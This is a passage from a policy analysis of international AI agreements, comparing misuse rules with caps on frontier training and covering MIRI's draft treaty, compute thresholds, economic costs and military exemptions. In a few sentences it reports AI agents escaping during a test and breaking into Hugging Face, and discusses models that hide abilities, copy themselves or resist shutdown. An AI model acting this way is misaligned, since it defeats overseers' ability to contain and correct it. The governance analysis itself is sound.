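| How much states delegate | Little: reports to a committee, with advice on request | Much more: inspections, and shared decisions on thresholds |
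| What a state loses if others cheat | Some safety, but its own policing still helps | Safety and its position against a rival |

Checking a misuse rule starts with reading published laws. It is harder to find out whether customs officers enforce them, but a mistake about one country's enforcement rarely threatens another country's survival. A single hidden project, however, could defeat the purpose of a loss-of-control limit. The draft treaty therefore supports separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance, and would supplement chip monitoring with interviews and whistleblowers. According to the draft, these checks could leak sensitive information.

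Enforcement could require even more delegation. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any party could halt another's development by withholding its key. Few governments would accept this easily. His own scenario assumes that the parties have no such keys and comply mainly because breaking the agreement would damage their reputations.

Lax enforcement of a misuse rule hurts other countries. APLN's analysis argues that export controls need to cover every capable state, and preferably every important transit port, because dangerous goods will otherwise pass through the gaps. Even so, a government gains nothing by ignoring its own terrorists when a neighbour fails to police theirs. A training limit is different because if a rival secretly breaks it, a government that complies faces almost the same danger as before and also falls behind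 the rival.

The contrast weakens when a misuse rule restricts what companies may build or publish. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can screen users, much as the delivery company DHL screens shipments and customers against sanctions lists. It can't do this once people have downloaded the model. If the only way to keep a dangerous biology model from terrorists is never to release it, a misuse rule restrains the state's own industry too.

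### Leaders, followers and countries with no frontier laboratory

A misuse rule is attractive to the country leading AI development because its companies already have some safeguards and other countries would do much of the extra policing, but a training limit threatens its lead. The institute's draft lists giving up the American lead among its drawbacks. The institute estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

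A close follower also has good reason to want terrorists kept away from powerful models, which was the subject of the protocol that Washington and Beijing announced in May 2026. A common limit on training, however, would benefit the follower by letting it catch up to the leader's level of computation, but then require it to stop just when it might hope to overtake. The follower might also suspect the leader of using the agreement to preserve an advantage in chips and research. Finke thinks governments' incentives may depend sensitively on the size of the gap. With a lead of several years, the leader could tolerate some delay and mistakes in verification, but with a lead of seven months it has much less room for either.

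A training limit prohibits nothing that a country with no frontier laboratory does today. Resolution 1540 suggests that a misuse rule might burden such a country more at first, since the country has to write laws, train officials and submit reports.

A training limit could constrain the country later, if it wants a frontier laboratory of its own. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, which could expand. The members would also control exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them. A country that hoped to enter the field in ten years would need the consent of governments that had entered earlier. A right to withdraw would help little, because leaving the treaty would not give the country the chips.

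Losing this option would matter little to a small island state that would never have built a frontier model. India or Brazil might value the option highly, as many countries without nuclear weapons value their right to civilian nuclear technology. The institute expects most countries to join once they understand the risks. It suggests offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, and using economic sanctions if those incentives fail. A state that joined under threat of sanctions would have consented only in a weak sense.

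### Isn't restraint in a state's own interest?

A supporter of training limits could object that this exaggerates how much sovereignty the limits take from states. A system that escapes human control would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else, so a government that restricts its laboratories is protecting its own people. The draft treaty argues from a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, and notes that governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for instance in the nuclear industry.

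Whether this works depends on how likely a government thinks a catastrophe is and what it expects its rival to do. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two rival states can each continue frontier development or stop. A state gains 5 by continuing. If only one continues, it gains another 6 from its lead and the other loses 6. Each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which is four-fifths as likely if only one continues as if both do. The table gives one state's expected result for three beliefs about the chance of catastrophe if both continue.

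| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both continue | +4 | −5 | −15 |
| Only this state continues | +10.2 | +3 | −5 |
| Only the rival continues | −6.8 | −14 | −22 |

With a 10 per cent chance, for example, continuing alone brings 5 + 6 − 8 = +3.

A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent doesn't want the agreement even if its rival keeps it. At 10 per cent, both states are better off stopping than racing, but each would do better still by continuing in secret while the other stops. At 20 per cent, a state would rather stop if it knew its rival had stopped, but it would still be worse off stopping alone (−22) than racing (−15). A government this worried may therefore have no wish to cheat but still need to check that others aren't cheating.

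So the supporter is right that joint restraint can be in a state's own interest, but here only if both governments put the chance above 5 per cent. The draft treaty cites estimates of 10 to 25 per cent from Amodei and 20 per cent from Bengio for some kind of catastrophe. It also cites a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Assuming that AI came to outperform humans at every task, 38 per cent of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, so most put it lower. President Trump has publicly mocked the idea.

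The size of the loss matters too. If a government counts human extinction as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, even a 1 per cent chance is enough for it to prefer that both states stop. Governments that disagree about the odds might therefore still agree on a limit if none of them puts the chance close to zero, but they would have to trust each other to keep it.

AI companies are already in a similar position. Some of their leaders have warned of enormous danger while continuing to build more powerful models, and the draft treaty calls this a collective action problem. It reports that Elon Musk joined the race believing it would happen without him. If belief in the danger has not stopped the companies, it may not stop governments either.

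### Should misuse rules come first?

GCSP's opinion piece argues that states usually begin with narrow, practical measures and expand them later, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. On that view, governments should agree on rules against misuse now and leave limits on training until they trust each other more.

The main treaties restraining states' own nuclear, biological and chemical weapons date from 1968, 1972 and 1993. The Security Council added its rule about terrorists, Resolution 1540, in 2004. The resolution is therefore not a precedent for agreeing on rules against terrorists' use of AI before limits on states' own AI.

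Starting with rules against misuse could help if they also prepared for later limits against loss of control. Protecting a model's weights from theft may also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Testing before release and sharing incident reports would provide evidence about both dangers. But criminal laws and user screening do little to show whether a rival state is complying with a limit on training. Similarly, two decades of work under UN Security Council resolution 1540 have improved export controls in many countries but have not given its committee any power to inspect the nuclear powers' weapons laboratories.

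Misuse rules could also delay limits on training. A government could sign them, say it had dealt with catastrophic AI risk, and resist further talks. If the leading states restricted chip exports in the name of stopping terrorists, their rivals might see this as an attempt to hold them back and become less willing to negotiate.

Waiting is also risky, because terrorists could misuse existing models while governments spent years arguing about future ones. It is probably better to agree on misuse first but include duties that also apply to government laboratories, such as securing weights and reporting escapes. The drafters could borrow from resolution 1540, which provides that its obligations do not alter states' duties under the existing weapons treaties. A similar clause could state that the misuse rules neither replace talks on frontier training nor decide their outcome.

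## How far would limits on frontier training reach into the economy?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defines superintelligence in its draft treaty as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Preventing the development of such AI fits the purpose of an agreement limited to catastrophic risks, but to do it, governments would have to regulate university computer clusters, chip factories and some of what researchers publish.

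Aaron Scher and three colleagues, who published the draft in November 2025, think the halt could last decades.

### What the draft would restrict

The draft sets three limits on training. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and the draft measures other chips against it.

| Training computation | Rule above this level | Time on 16 H100s |
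|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve and monitor the run | About 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of models that already exist | About six months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training of new models | About five years |

These limits are low. The draft would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which California and New York start to regulate developers. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, and the first was GPT-4, from 2023. A company could therefore train a new model only if it used less than a tenth of GPT-4's computation. Scher and colleagues understate this cut when they describe 10²⁴ as slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴.

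A university that wanted to train a model between the first and last limits would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body and use only approved methods. Inspectors from the United States and China would then have to approve the run on site and in writing, even if the university was in Brazil. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

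Within 120 days, governments would also have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners of large data centres could keep them and continue serving customers under inspection, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into someone else's building and use them remotely. The deadline looks hard to meet, since governments are expected to register the smallest of these clusters only in the second year, according to an appendix to the draft.

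Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members of the agreement would need permission to sell any advanced chip, including phone processors, to a non-member.

Finally, the draft restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and on better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, but work on specific uses such as drug discovery would stay legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

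Inspectors could demand access to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the American and Chinese members of the governing council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies.

### The arithmetic of 16 chips

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that speed:

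16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At this rate, 10²² FLOP takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore pass the monitoring limit in secret but would need about five years to reach the ban.

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years. They assume that the chips use less precise numbers, which doubles their top speed, and that they run at 50 per cent of that doubled speed. Two years is a much smaller margin than five against a determined cheat.

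A hundred such clusters working together would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, if the connections between them caused no delay. The draft therefore treats clusters that work together as one and restricts research into training across many sites.

The limit on chips depends on the limit on training. If governments banned only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and kept the same five-year margin, they could ignore clusters of up to 1,600 H100s. A cluster of that size would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, so the rules would not apply to nearly all universities and most ordinary companies. Larger clusters are also easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips but are unsure about one with 1,000.

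The argument for the lower limit is that nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous system. The worry is reasonable, but much of the treaty's economic reach comes from this caution rather than from the aim of preventing a catastrophe.

### Why the rules would reach more people each year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The draft assumes that the computation needed falls to a third each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written by one of the draft's four authors, cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, so 16 chips could train it in 18 days. At the faster rate, the same reduction would take less than 14 months.

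Governments would have to lower both the training limits and the chip limit to keep the same capability out of reach. At the slower rate, the limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after a year and fewer than two after two years. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer hardware, so the rules would cover home computers in roughly four years.

The most advanced models, by contrast, have become more expensive to train. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the training cost at $50,000 for GPT-2 and $41 million for GPT-4. A rule that applies only to the most advanced models at any given time therefore covers a few rich companies, while one set at a fixed level of capability covers more people every year as that level becomes cheaper to reach.

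The restrictions on research are meant to slow this process. If they failed, the treaty would have to become more intrusive, or it would lose its effect. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that frontier abilities may become widely available anyway, because extra computation brings diminishing returns and smaller developers catch up. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

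According to Barnett, a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Existing compute thresholds place no duties on running models, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). If someone had already trained a dangerous model, governments would have to watch even very small clusters. MIRI's researchers cite this as a reason to act early, while a limit on training might still be enough.

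Continued chip production also makes a pause harder to sustain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding computers during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need to catch the leader falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. As that time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

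Gan chose these numbers for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the mechanism helps explain why the draft would let its council limit the world's yearly output of AI chips. Such a limit would also address a danger described in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that laboratories would resume after a pause with more computing power and advance faster than before. The limit on training would then become a production quota for a whole industry.

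### Would testing and reporting be enough?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that existing training thresholds only subject developers to more scrutiny. Developers above a threshold may have to test their models before release and report serious incidents.

| | Training cap in MIRI's draft | Testing before release | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is regulated | Owners of more than 16 H100s, chip makers and some researchers | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models |
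| What they give up | Larger new models, some research and some exports | Time, and perhaps the release of a model that fails | Staff time and perhaps reputation |
| What they disclose | Code, training data, and the location and use of chips | Test results, and sometimes access to the model | What went wrong, once it has happened |
| Main weakness | Secret training and falling costs | The dangerous model already exists | The harm may already have happened |

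Measures less restrictive than a training ban can do a lot to prevent misuse. A terrorist usually needs access to a model, so a developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can add safeguards or keep the model private. Banning all large training runs to prevent misuse would also block many harmless models.

The lighter tools protect less well against loss of control, because a system can escape during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Deleting a model that proved dangerous might not reassure other countries either, since, as Barnett points out, its owner could hardly prove that no copies remained.

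Much therefore depends on how much warning developers would get. Governments can tighten the rules as evidence accumulates if abilities grow gradually and tests detect them, but the first clear evidence may come too late if a model can hide its abilities or gain dangerous ones suddenly.

Governments could also choose something between the two, such as registering large data centres, tracking new chips and notifying one another of the biggest training runs without banning any. The draft proposes steps like these for its early stages. These steps would reveal more to a rival than incident reports do, but developers would give up little else. Barnett thinks governments can keep the option of stopping later at fairly low cost if they act before chips spread more widely. He also argues that slowing or steering AI would take largely the same monitoring as halting it, so a government that wanted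 only a mild limit would still need most of the inspection system.

### What would a cap cost?

The draft concedes that its treaty would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but it does not estimate the size of these costs.

According to a 2026 report in Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about 725 billion dollars of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres. Data centres also run existing models for customers, so a cap on frontier training would not waste all of this investment. But companies would be unlikely to build so much if they expected no better models.

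Good estimates of the cost are scarce. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) reports having seen no great analysis of what would be lost with each year of a pause. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post by a private investor, models a two-year pause starting in 2028. In its central case, the S&P 500 index of American shares immediately falls by 27.8 per cent, or about 20 trillion dollars, and recovers about a third of that within a year. The immediate fall ranges from 18.9 to 35.9 per cent, depending on how central AI is to economic growth and how much AI's value depends on new training runs.

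President Trump has objected to safety rules that would cost trillions of dollars, so a forecast like this could influence him even if it were several times too high.

The estimate may well be too high. The investor calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary, including one that economic growth without a pause would reach 30 per cent a year by 2040. The model also assumes that regulation would keep slowing AI after the pause, so its estimate covers more than the effects of the pause. It gives an "implied" loss of about 840 trillion dollars for AI companies that it values at only 37 trillion. A reader of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* on the forum LessWrong objected that it seemed to confuse the stock market with the economy, since money that leaves one industry goes into another.

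Estimates of lost output vary even more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth scenarios. In one, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds 0.12 percentage points to the world's yearly growth. In another, growth reaches 30 per cent a year. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the world economy at 111 trillion dollars in 2025. At that size, the extra output in a single year would be about 130 billion dollars in the first scenario and 31 trillion in the second. Both sums overstate the loss from a cap if existing models could deliver part of the extra output.

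RAND, an American research organisation, makes a comparison closer to the choice a cap presents, between a world in which AI only assists people and one in which it can replace them completely. Yearly growth is 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the second world, and the median difference is 2.6 points. RAND treats this as an upper bound because it assumes that fully autonomous AI would be safe, which supporters of a cap doubt.

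### Economic regulation under a safety heading?

Critics can fairly describe a treaty that controls who may make, sell or improve AI chips as economic regulation, whatever its purpose. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) sets out the general case against government oversight, including an estimate that regulation reduced economic growth by about 0.8 per cent a year from 1980 to 2012. That estimate covers rules of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how a cap on training would affect growth. The paper also describes the view that unimpeded AI development is necessary for national security.

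A cap could also protect the companies that are already ahead. They could keep selling the large models they had trained before the treaty, but no newcomer could legally train one to match.

Supporters reply that people could keep using today's AI. The draft allows this only if inspectors can tell what a data centre's chips are doing. If they can't, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues expect that chips secure enough for remote monitoring may take another two to five years to develop, and until then, continued use would depend on having inspectors on site. Barnett acknowledges that switching chips off would end the economic benefits of running existing models and make restraint much more costly.

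Supporters also reply that an uncontrolled system would do far more harm than a cap. American agencies generally value preventing one death at 10 million dollars. The economist Charles Jones explains in a Stanford GSB article (2026) that this makes avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than US output per head for a year. This is a strong argument for spending heavily on safety, but it supports a particular treaty only to the extent that the treaty would reduce the risk. A cap that a rival could secretly break might reduce it very little.

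*The Loss of Control Playbook* uses an estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that value, a cap that cost $6 trillion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The playbook also estimates that a slump as bad as the Great Depression would cost about $16.7 trillion, a figure it calls extremely conservative. If such a slump were the worst that could happen, the same cap would have to lower its probability by about 36 percentage points. A government that fears extinction can therefore justify an expensive cap, while one that expects only a severe but recoverable disaster would probably choose testing and reporting.

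## Can military AI be left out?

If a cap on frontier training covered only civilian work, a government could accept it and still train larger models at its defence ministry. Its rival would know this and might well assume it was doing so. But if the cap covered armed forces too, governments would have to limit a technology they badly want for war and let foreigners inspect some of their most secret buildings. Most of this loss of sovereignty would fall on the United States and China, and an agreement on frontier AI can't achieve much without them.

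So far, the drafters of AI rules have mostly avoided the choice by leaving military AI out.

### How existing texts exclude it

A single sentence in the Council of Europe's convention, reprinted in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), excludes "matters relating to national defence". The Council of Europe says the drafters took this wording from its statute, so the exclusion follows a general rule of the organisation rather than a particular judgement about AI.

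National security has a separate and weaker exemption. Governments need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention still covers a dual-use system when its owner intends to use it for other purposes. If a spy agency and a city's traffic police used the same camera software, the convention would normally apply only to the police.

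The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that people market or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* shows. The act's explanatory text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, covers several mixed cases:

- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the system must comply.
- If an army buys a civilian system and uses it in war, that use is exempt.
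- If a police force or an aid agency starts using a military system, the new user must make sure it complies.

Negotiators settled this exclusion near the end of their talks. The law blog Verfassungsblog points out that national security, which is exempt, is hard to distinguish in practice from public security, which isn't.

The word "exclusively" means a company selling a frontier model to the public can't escape the act by also selling it to an army. But the act's duties for general-purpose models apply to developers that place them on the European market. A defence ministry that trained a model for its own use would not be doing that, so its model would probably fall outside these duties even without the military exclusion.

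The UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel are limited to non-military AI, and the wording of that limit became stricter during the negotiations. One draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing an earlier UN compact. In the next draft, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), applies the limit to everything the two bodies do. The panel therefore has no mandate to assess military AI, even where it might increase the risk of losing control of AI.

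The UN General Assembly's separate *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* has the opposite limit, covering military systems from the earliest design stage but not civilian AI. Many frontier models belong to both domains.

Guterres acknowledged the problem when he opened the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he says the Dialogue is about civilian AI but that AI "does not respect that line", because the same models and chips are now on the battlefield. He is mainly worried about weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control, which he wants international law to ban. Many such weapons would kill too few people at a time to fall under a catastrophe-only agreement, but his point about models and chips applies equally to frontier training.

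### Why the line is hard to hold

The same AI model can summarise contracts for a law firm and intercepted messages for an army. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell models to the public. A treaty that limited the training of these companies' models would affect military AI even if it never mentioned armed forces.

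If a treaty exempted defence work, a company that wanted to exceed the cap could become a contractor to its defence ministry. The same engineers could train the model in the same building and later use what they had learned in a commercial product. Outsiders would struggle to prove that the project had never been military.

Governments have negotiated before over which uses of a technology count as peaceful. Rockwood (2017), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, recounts how Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 that nuclear propulsion was "a peaceful application of nuclear energy", even in submarines. The standard inspection agreement treats submarine fuel as a non-peaceful use, but the two countries obtained different wording in theirs, which refers to "special procedures".

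Inspections of civilian sites can also expose military work. If the army rents chips in a commercial data centre, inspectors checking that nobody there is training a forbidden model may learn how many chips the army uses and when it uses them most, which could reveal that an operation is coming. The government could move its military work to separate buildings, but it would then want to exempt those buildings from inspection, and they would be an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

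Komaitis (2026) argues in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* that leaving security out of the Dialogue would push the most important conversations elsewhere. He thinks letting security take over would be an equal mistake, because governments would then share less information and cooperate less on technical questions. The same tension would be more acute in a treaty with inspectors.

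### Offensive cyber capability

Cyberattack is the hardest case because governments want this capability but fear anyone else having it. It is also difficult to separate from defence. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a system that helps defenders find software weaknesses may also help attackers exploit them faster.

This conflict is older than frontier AI. In 2017 hackers published a tool for breaking into Windows computers that, by most accounts, the US National Security Agency had built for its own operations. Within weeks, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

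The US government has since treated commercial AI models as a similar danger. According to Komaitis, a US export control directive in 2026 forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline worldwide over cybersecurity fears. A government can regard a civilian product as a security threat while its own agencies seek the same abilities.

A catastrophe-only agreement could forbid states to develop AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, but few capable states would agree, since they would lose tools for spying and sabotage as well as a way to test their own networks. It could instead apply only to criminals and terrorists. States would accept that much more readily, but as WannaCry showed, a tool built for a state can end up with someone else.

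A rule that applied only to criminals and terrorists would also leave out an important loss-of-control risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. A military cyber unit would have reason to test similar agents, and it couldn't use a model that refused to attack computers. It would have to rely mainly on limiting where the agent could go and on being able to stop it. If those safeguards failed, the agent could do as much harm as one from a civilian laboratory.

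### The submarine exemption

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear explosives, but not to use nuclear energy for other military purposes such as powering submarines. The standard inspection agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, therefore has a paragraph 14 that lets these states withdraw uranium from inspection under certain conditions. Rockwood lists them:

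1. The state tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the activity and confirms that it hasn't promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes.
2. It promises not to make nuclear explosives from the material in the meantime.
3. It agrees with the agency on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop. They resume when the material returns to peaceful use.
4. It keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and of any exports.

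The arrangement must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) reports that the drafters also rejected a proposal to require the IAEA's governing board to approve each arrangement. Some of them argued that no country should be able to block a lawful use just because it disliked that use.

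More than fifty years later, no state has completed such an arrangement. Canada tried in the late 1980s but eventually dropped the plan. It had considered withdrawing the uranium before sending it abroad for enrichment, while the agency wanted withdrawal as late as possible. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are now in talks with the agency. A South Korean official quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* said the main challenge was to protect military secrets while verifying that nobody diverts material.

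Australia is acquiring nuclear-powered submarines with help from Britain and the United States under the AUKUS pact. In *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement from the Australian mission in Vienna, the three countries promise that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted any declared material. Critics doubt that this is enough. According to a circular on the IAEA website, the project's fuel amounts to four tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 nuclear explosives.

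States are also arguing again over who must approve monitoring. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that in November 2026 China wanted the IAEA's board and all member states to decide how the agency would monitor South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate.

An AI treaty could copy this approach by letting states move a declared number of chips into military data centres that inspectors wouldn't enter. Chips, like uranium, are physical objects that inspectors can count. But there are two big differences.

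South Korea plans to fuel its submarine reactors with uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. Weapons typically need more than 90 per cent, so South Korea would have to enrich the fuel further to make one. But a military data centre could train a forbidden model without any change to its chips.

A trained model can also be stored separately from the chips. A ministry could return every chip to civilian use and keep a copy of the model, and even a perfect count of the chips would not reveal the copy.

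The exemption would therefore have to be small. Even at full speed, a thousand H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A government might accept a limit of a thousand chips for a small research programme, but probably not for armed forces that use AI every day.

Paragraph 14 is also a rule for states without nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show that the United States or China would declare what their military programmes hold.

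### The exemption for protective work

The Biological Weapons Convention has no military exemption. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it permits or bans types and quantities of an agent according to their purpose, and it allows only "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An army may therefore keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine.

Even this narrow exemption leaves room for argument. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how to defend against it. American officials had disagreed about whether the convention allowed this. The convention also has no inspectors, so it gave outsiders no way to check what the Soviet Union's secret programme was for.

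An exemption for protective work would make an AI treaty much easier for armed forces to accept, but it would be too broad for cyber operations. The best way to test a network is to attack it, so a military laboratory could honestly describe a powerful attacking agent as protective. A limit on quantity wouldn't help either, because anyone with one copy of a model can make a thousand.

The exemption would suit biology better. A treaty could let a few declared laboratories use AI to study dangerous pathogens for vaccine research, and require them to restrict access to the AI model. The convention's limits on materials would still apply, because a design is useless as a weapon until someone makes the pathogen.

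### Rules that apply whoever runs the system

A treaty could also avoid having to distinguish civilian from military AI by forbidding certain outcomes or behaviour, whoever runs the system. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons takes this approach, as does the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026. The table compares three rules of this type with a training limit that has no military exemption.

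| Rule | What armed forces would give up | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI must not decide to launch nuclear weapons | Little, since leaders want to keep this decision | Almost nothing, because command systems are secret |
| Nobody may use AI to make biological weapons | Nothing that the 1972 convention allows | Some laboratories and purchases, if states allow visits |
| Cyber agents must have limits on their spread and a way to stop them | Some methods of attack | Mostly the effects, and any code that victims recover |
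| Nobody may train a model above a fixed amount of computation | Potentially a great deal | Large data centres, if inspectors can enter military ones |

Stuxnet suggests that states might accept the rule on cyber agents. This computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged machines Iran used to enrich uranium, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its creators programmed it to stop spreading on a set date in 2012. Outside researchers were able to verify this limit by taking the code apart, without visiting a military base.

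They could do so only after the worm had spread far beyond its target. An AI agent might also leave less evidence, because the model controlling it could stay on the attacker's computers. Victims would then see what the agent did but not what limits it had, and they might not know which country had sent it.

Tests before use would give earlier warning. A government could test its military models for attempts to copy themselves or resist being switched off, and share only the results. Its rival would have to trust those results or send inspectors with sealed tests that returned only a pass or a fail. The inspectors would still need proof that the model they tested was the one in service and that nobody had altered it afterward.

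Rules on outcomes preserve more military freedom than a limit on training, and they could cover some dangers that a civilian-only treaty would miss. They are worth having where governments already want to follow them, as with human control of nuclear weapons. But a ban on escapes will not reassure a government that believes a sufficiently capable model might escape despite its owner's precautions, because the first proof of a violation could be a catastrophe.

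## Do agreements that start narrow stay narrow?

In September 2026, Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift toward global governance. The AI summits give that worry some basis, since their main theme moved from safety to access and growth in little more than two years. A government that expects a catastrophe-only agreement to widen in scope will consider how much sovereignty it could later lose when deciding whether to join, even if it likes every clause of the first text.

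The three-state example shows how much this can matter. The leading AI state gains 2 from a treaty with misuse rules only, but ends up at −5 if the treaty also limits training. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that members will add those limits, and that it could neither refuse them nor leave. Its expected result is

2(1 − p) − 5p = 2 − 7p

The country stays out if p, the chance that the treaty grows, is above 2/7 (about 29 per cent). If it could leave when the limits were added, with a payoff of −3 for wasted effort and a damaged reputation, its expected payoff from joining would be 2 − 5p, and it would join if p was below 40 per cent. If it could reject the limits without penalty and keep the original treaty, it would join whatever the value of p.

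A cautious government therefore needs to know how an agreement can expand and whether it could refuse the expansion. Four regimes grew beyond their original subject, each in a different way. They are well-known cases of growth, so we can't infer from them how often narrow agreements expand.

### Money laundering: new standards from a small body

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop criminals from laundering drug money. It added terrorist finance in 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. Its 2018–19 annual report describes new global standards it set, with G20 support, for virtual assets such as Bitcoin. FATF had revised its original 1990 recommendations four times by 2012, according to ESAAMLG, the regional body for eastern and southern Africa.

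No parliament had to ratify these changes, because the recommendations are not a treaty. FATF's members agree on them by consensus, so each member accepted every addition. But according to the Bank of Mongolia's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, FATF has only 40 members, while some 200 countries and territories have committed to the standards, most through nine regional bodies.

A country outside FATF can legally ignore a new recommendation, but FATF may then put it on a published list of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks treat customers in listed countries as risky, which makes payments slower and more expensive. Many governments have changed their laws to get off a list or stay off one.

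Some of the standards also later became law. According to FATF's history of its first thirty years, UN Security Council resolution 2462, passed in 2019, made one of FATF's principles on terrorist finance binding. A recommendation from a small group thus became a legal duty for every UN member, and none of them had to ratify it.

FATF has grown, but all its subjects concern people who move money secretly for dangerous or criminal ends, and it has not become a general regulator of banks. Most of its rules, like resolution 1540 on terrorists and weapons, also give governments more power over people in their territory. An AI agreement against misuse could grow in much the same way. A few countries with frontier laboratories might write testing standards, extend them to new dangers every few years, and sell advanced chips only to countries that adopted them.

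### Disease: amendments that bind unless a state objects

The International Health Regulations (IHR) began in 1951 under another name and covered six diseases. By the 1980s they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS, a new and deadly lung disease, spread from China in 2003, the regulations did not oblige China to report it.

Governments replaced the list in 2005. The regulations now cover any illness that could seriously harm people, whatever its source, and the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency. States accepted this much broader scope largely because the short list had just failed.

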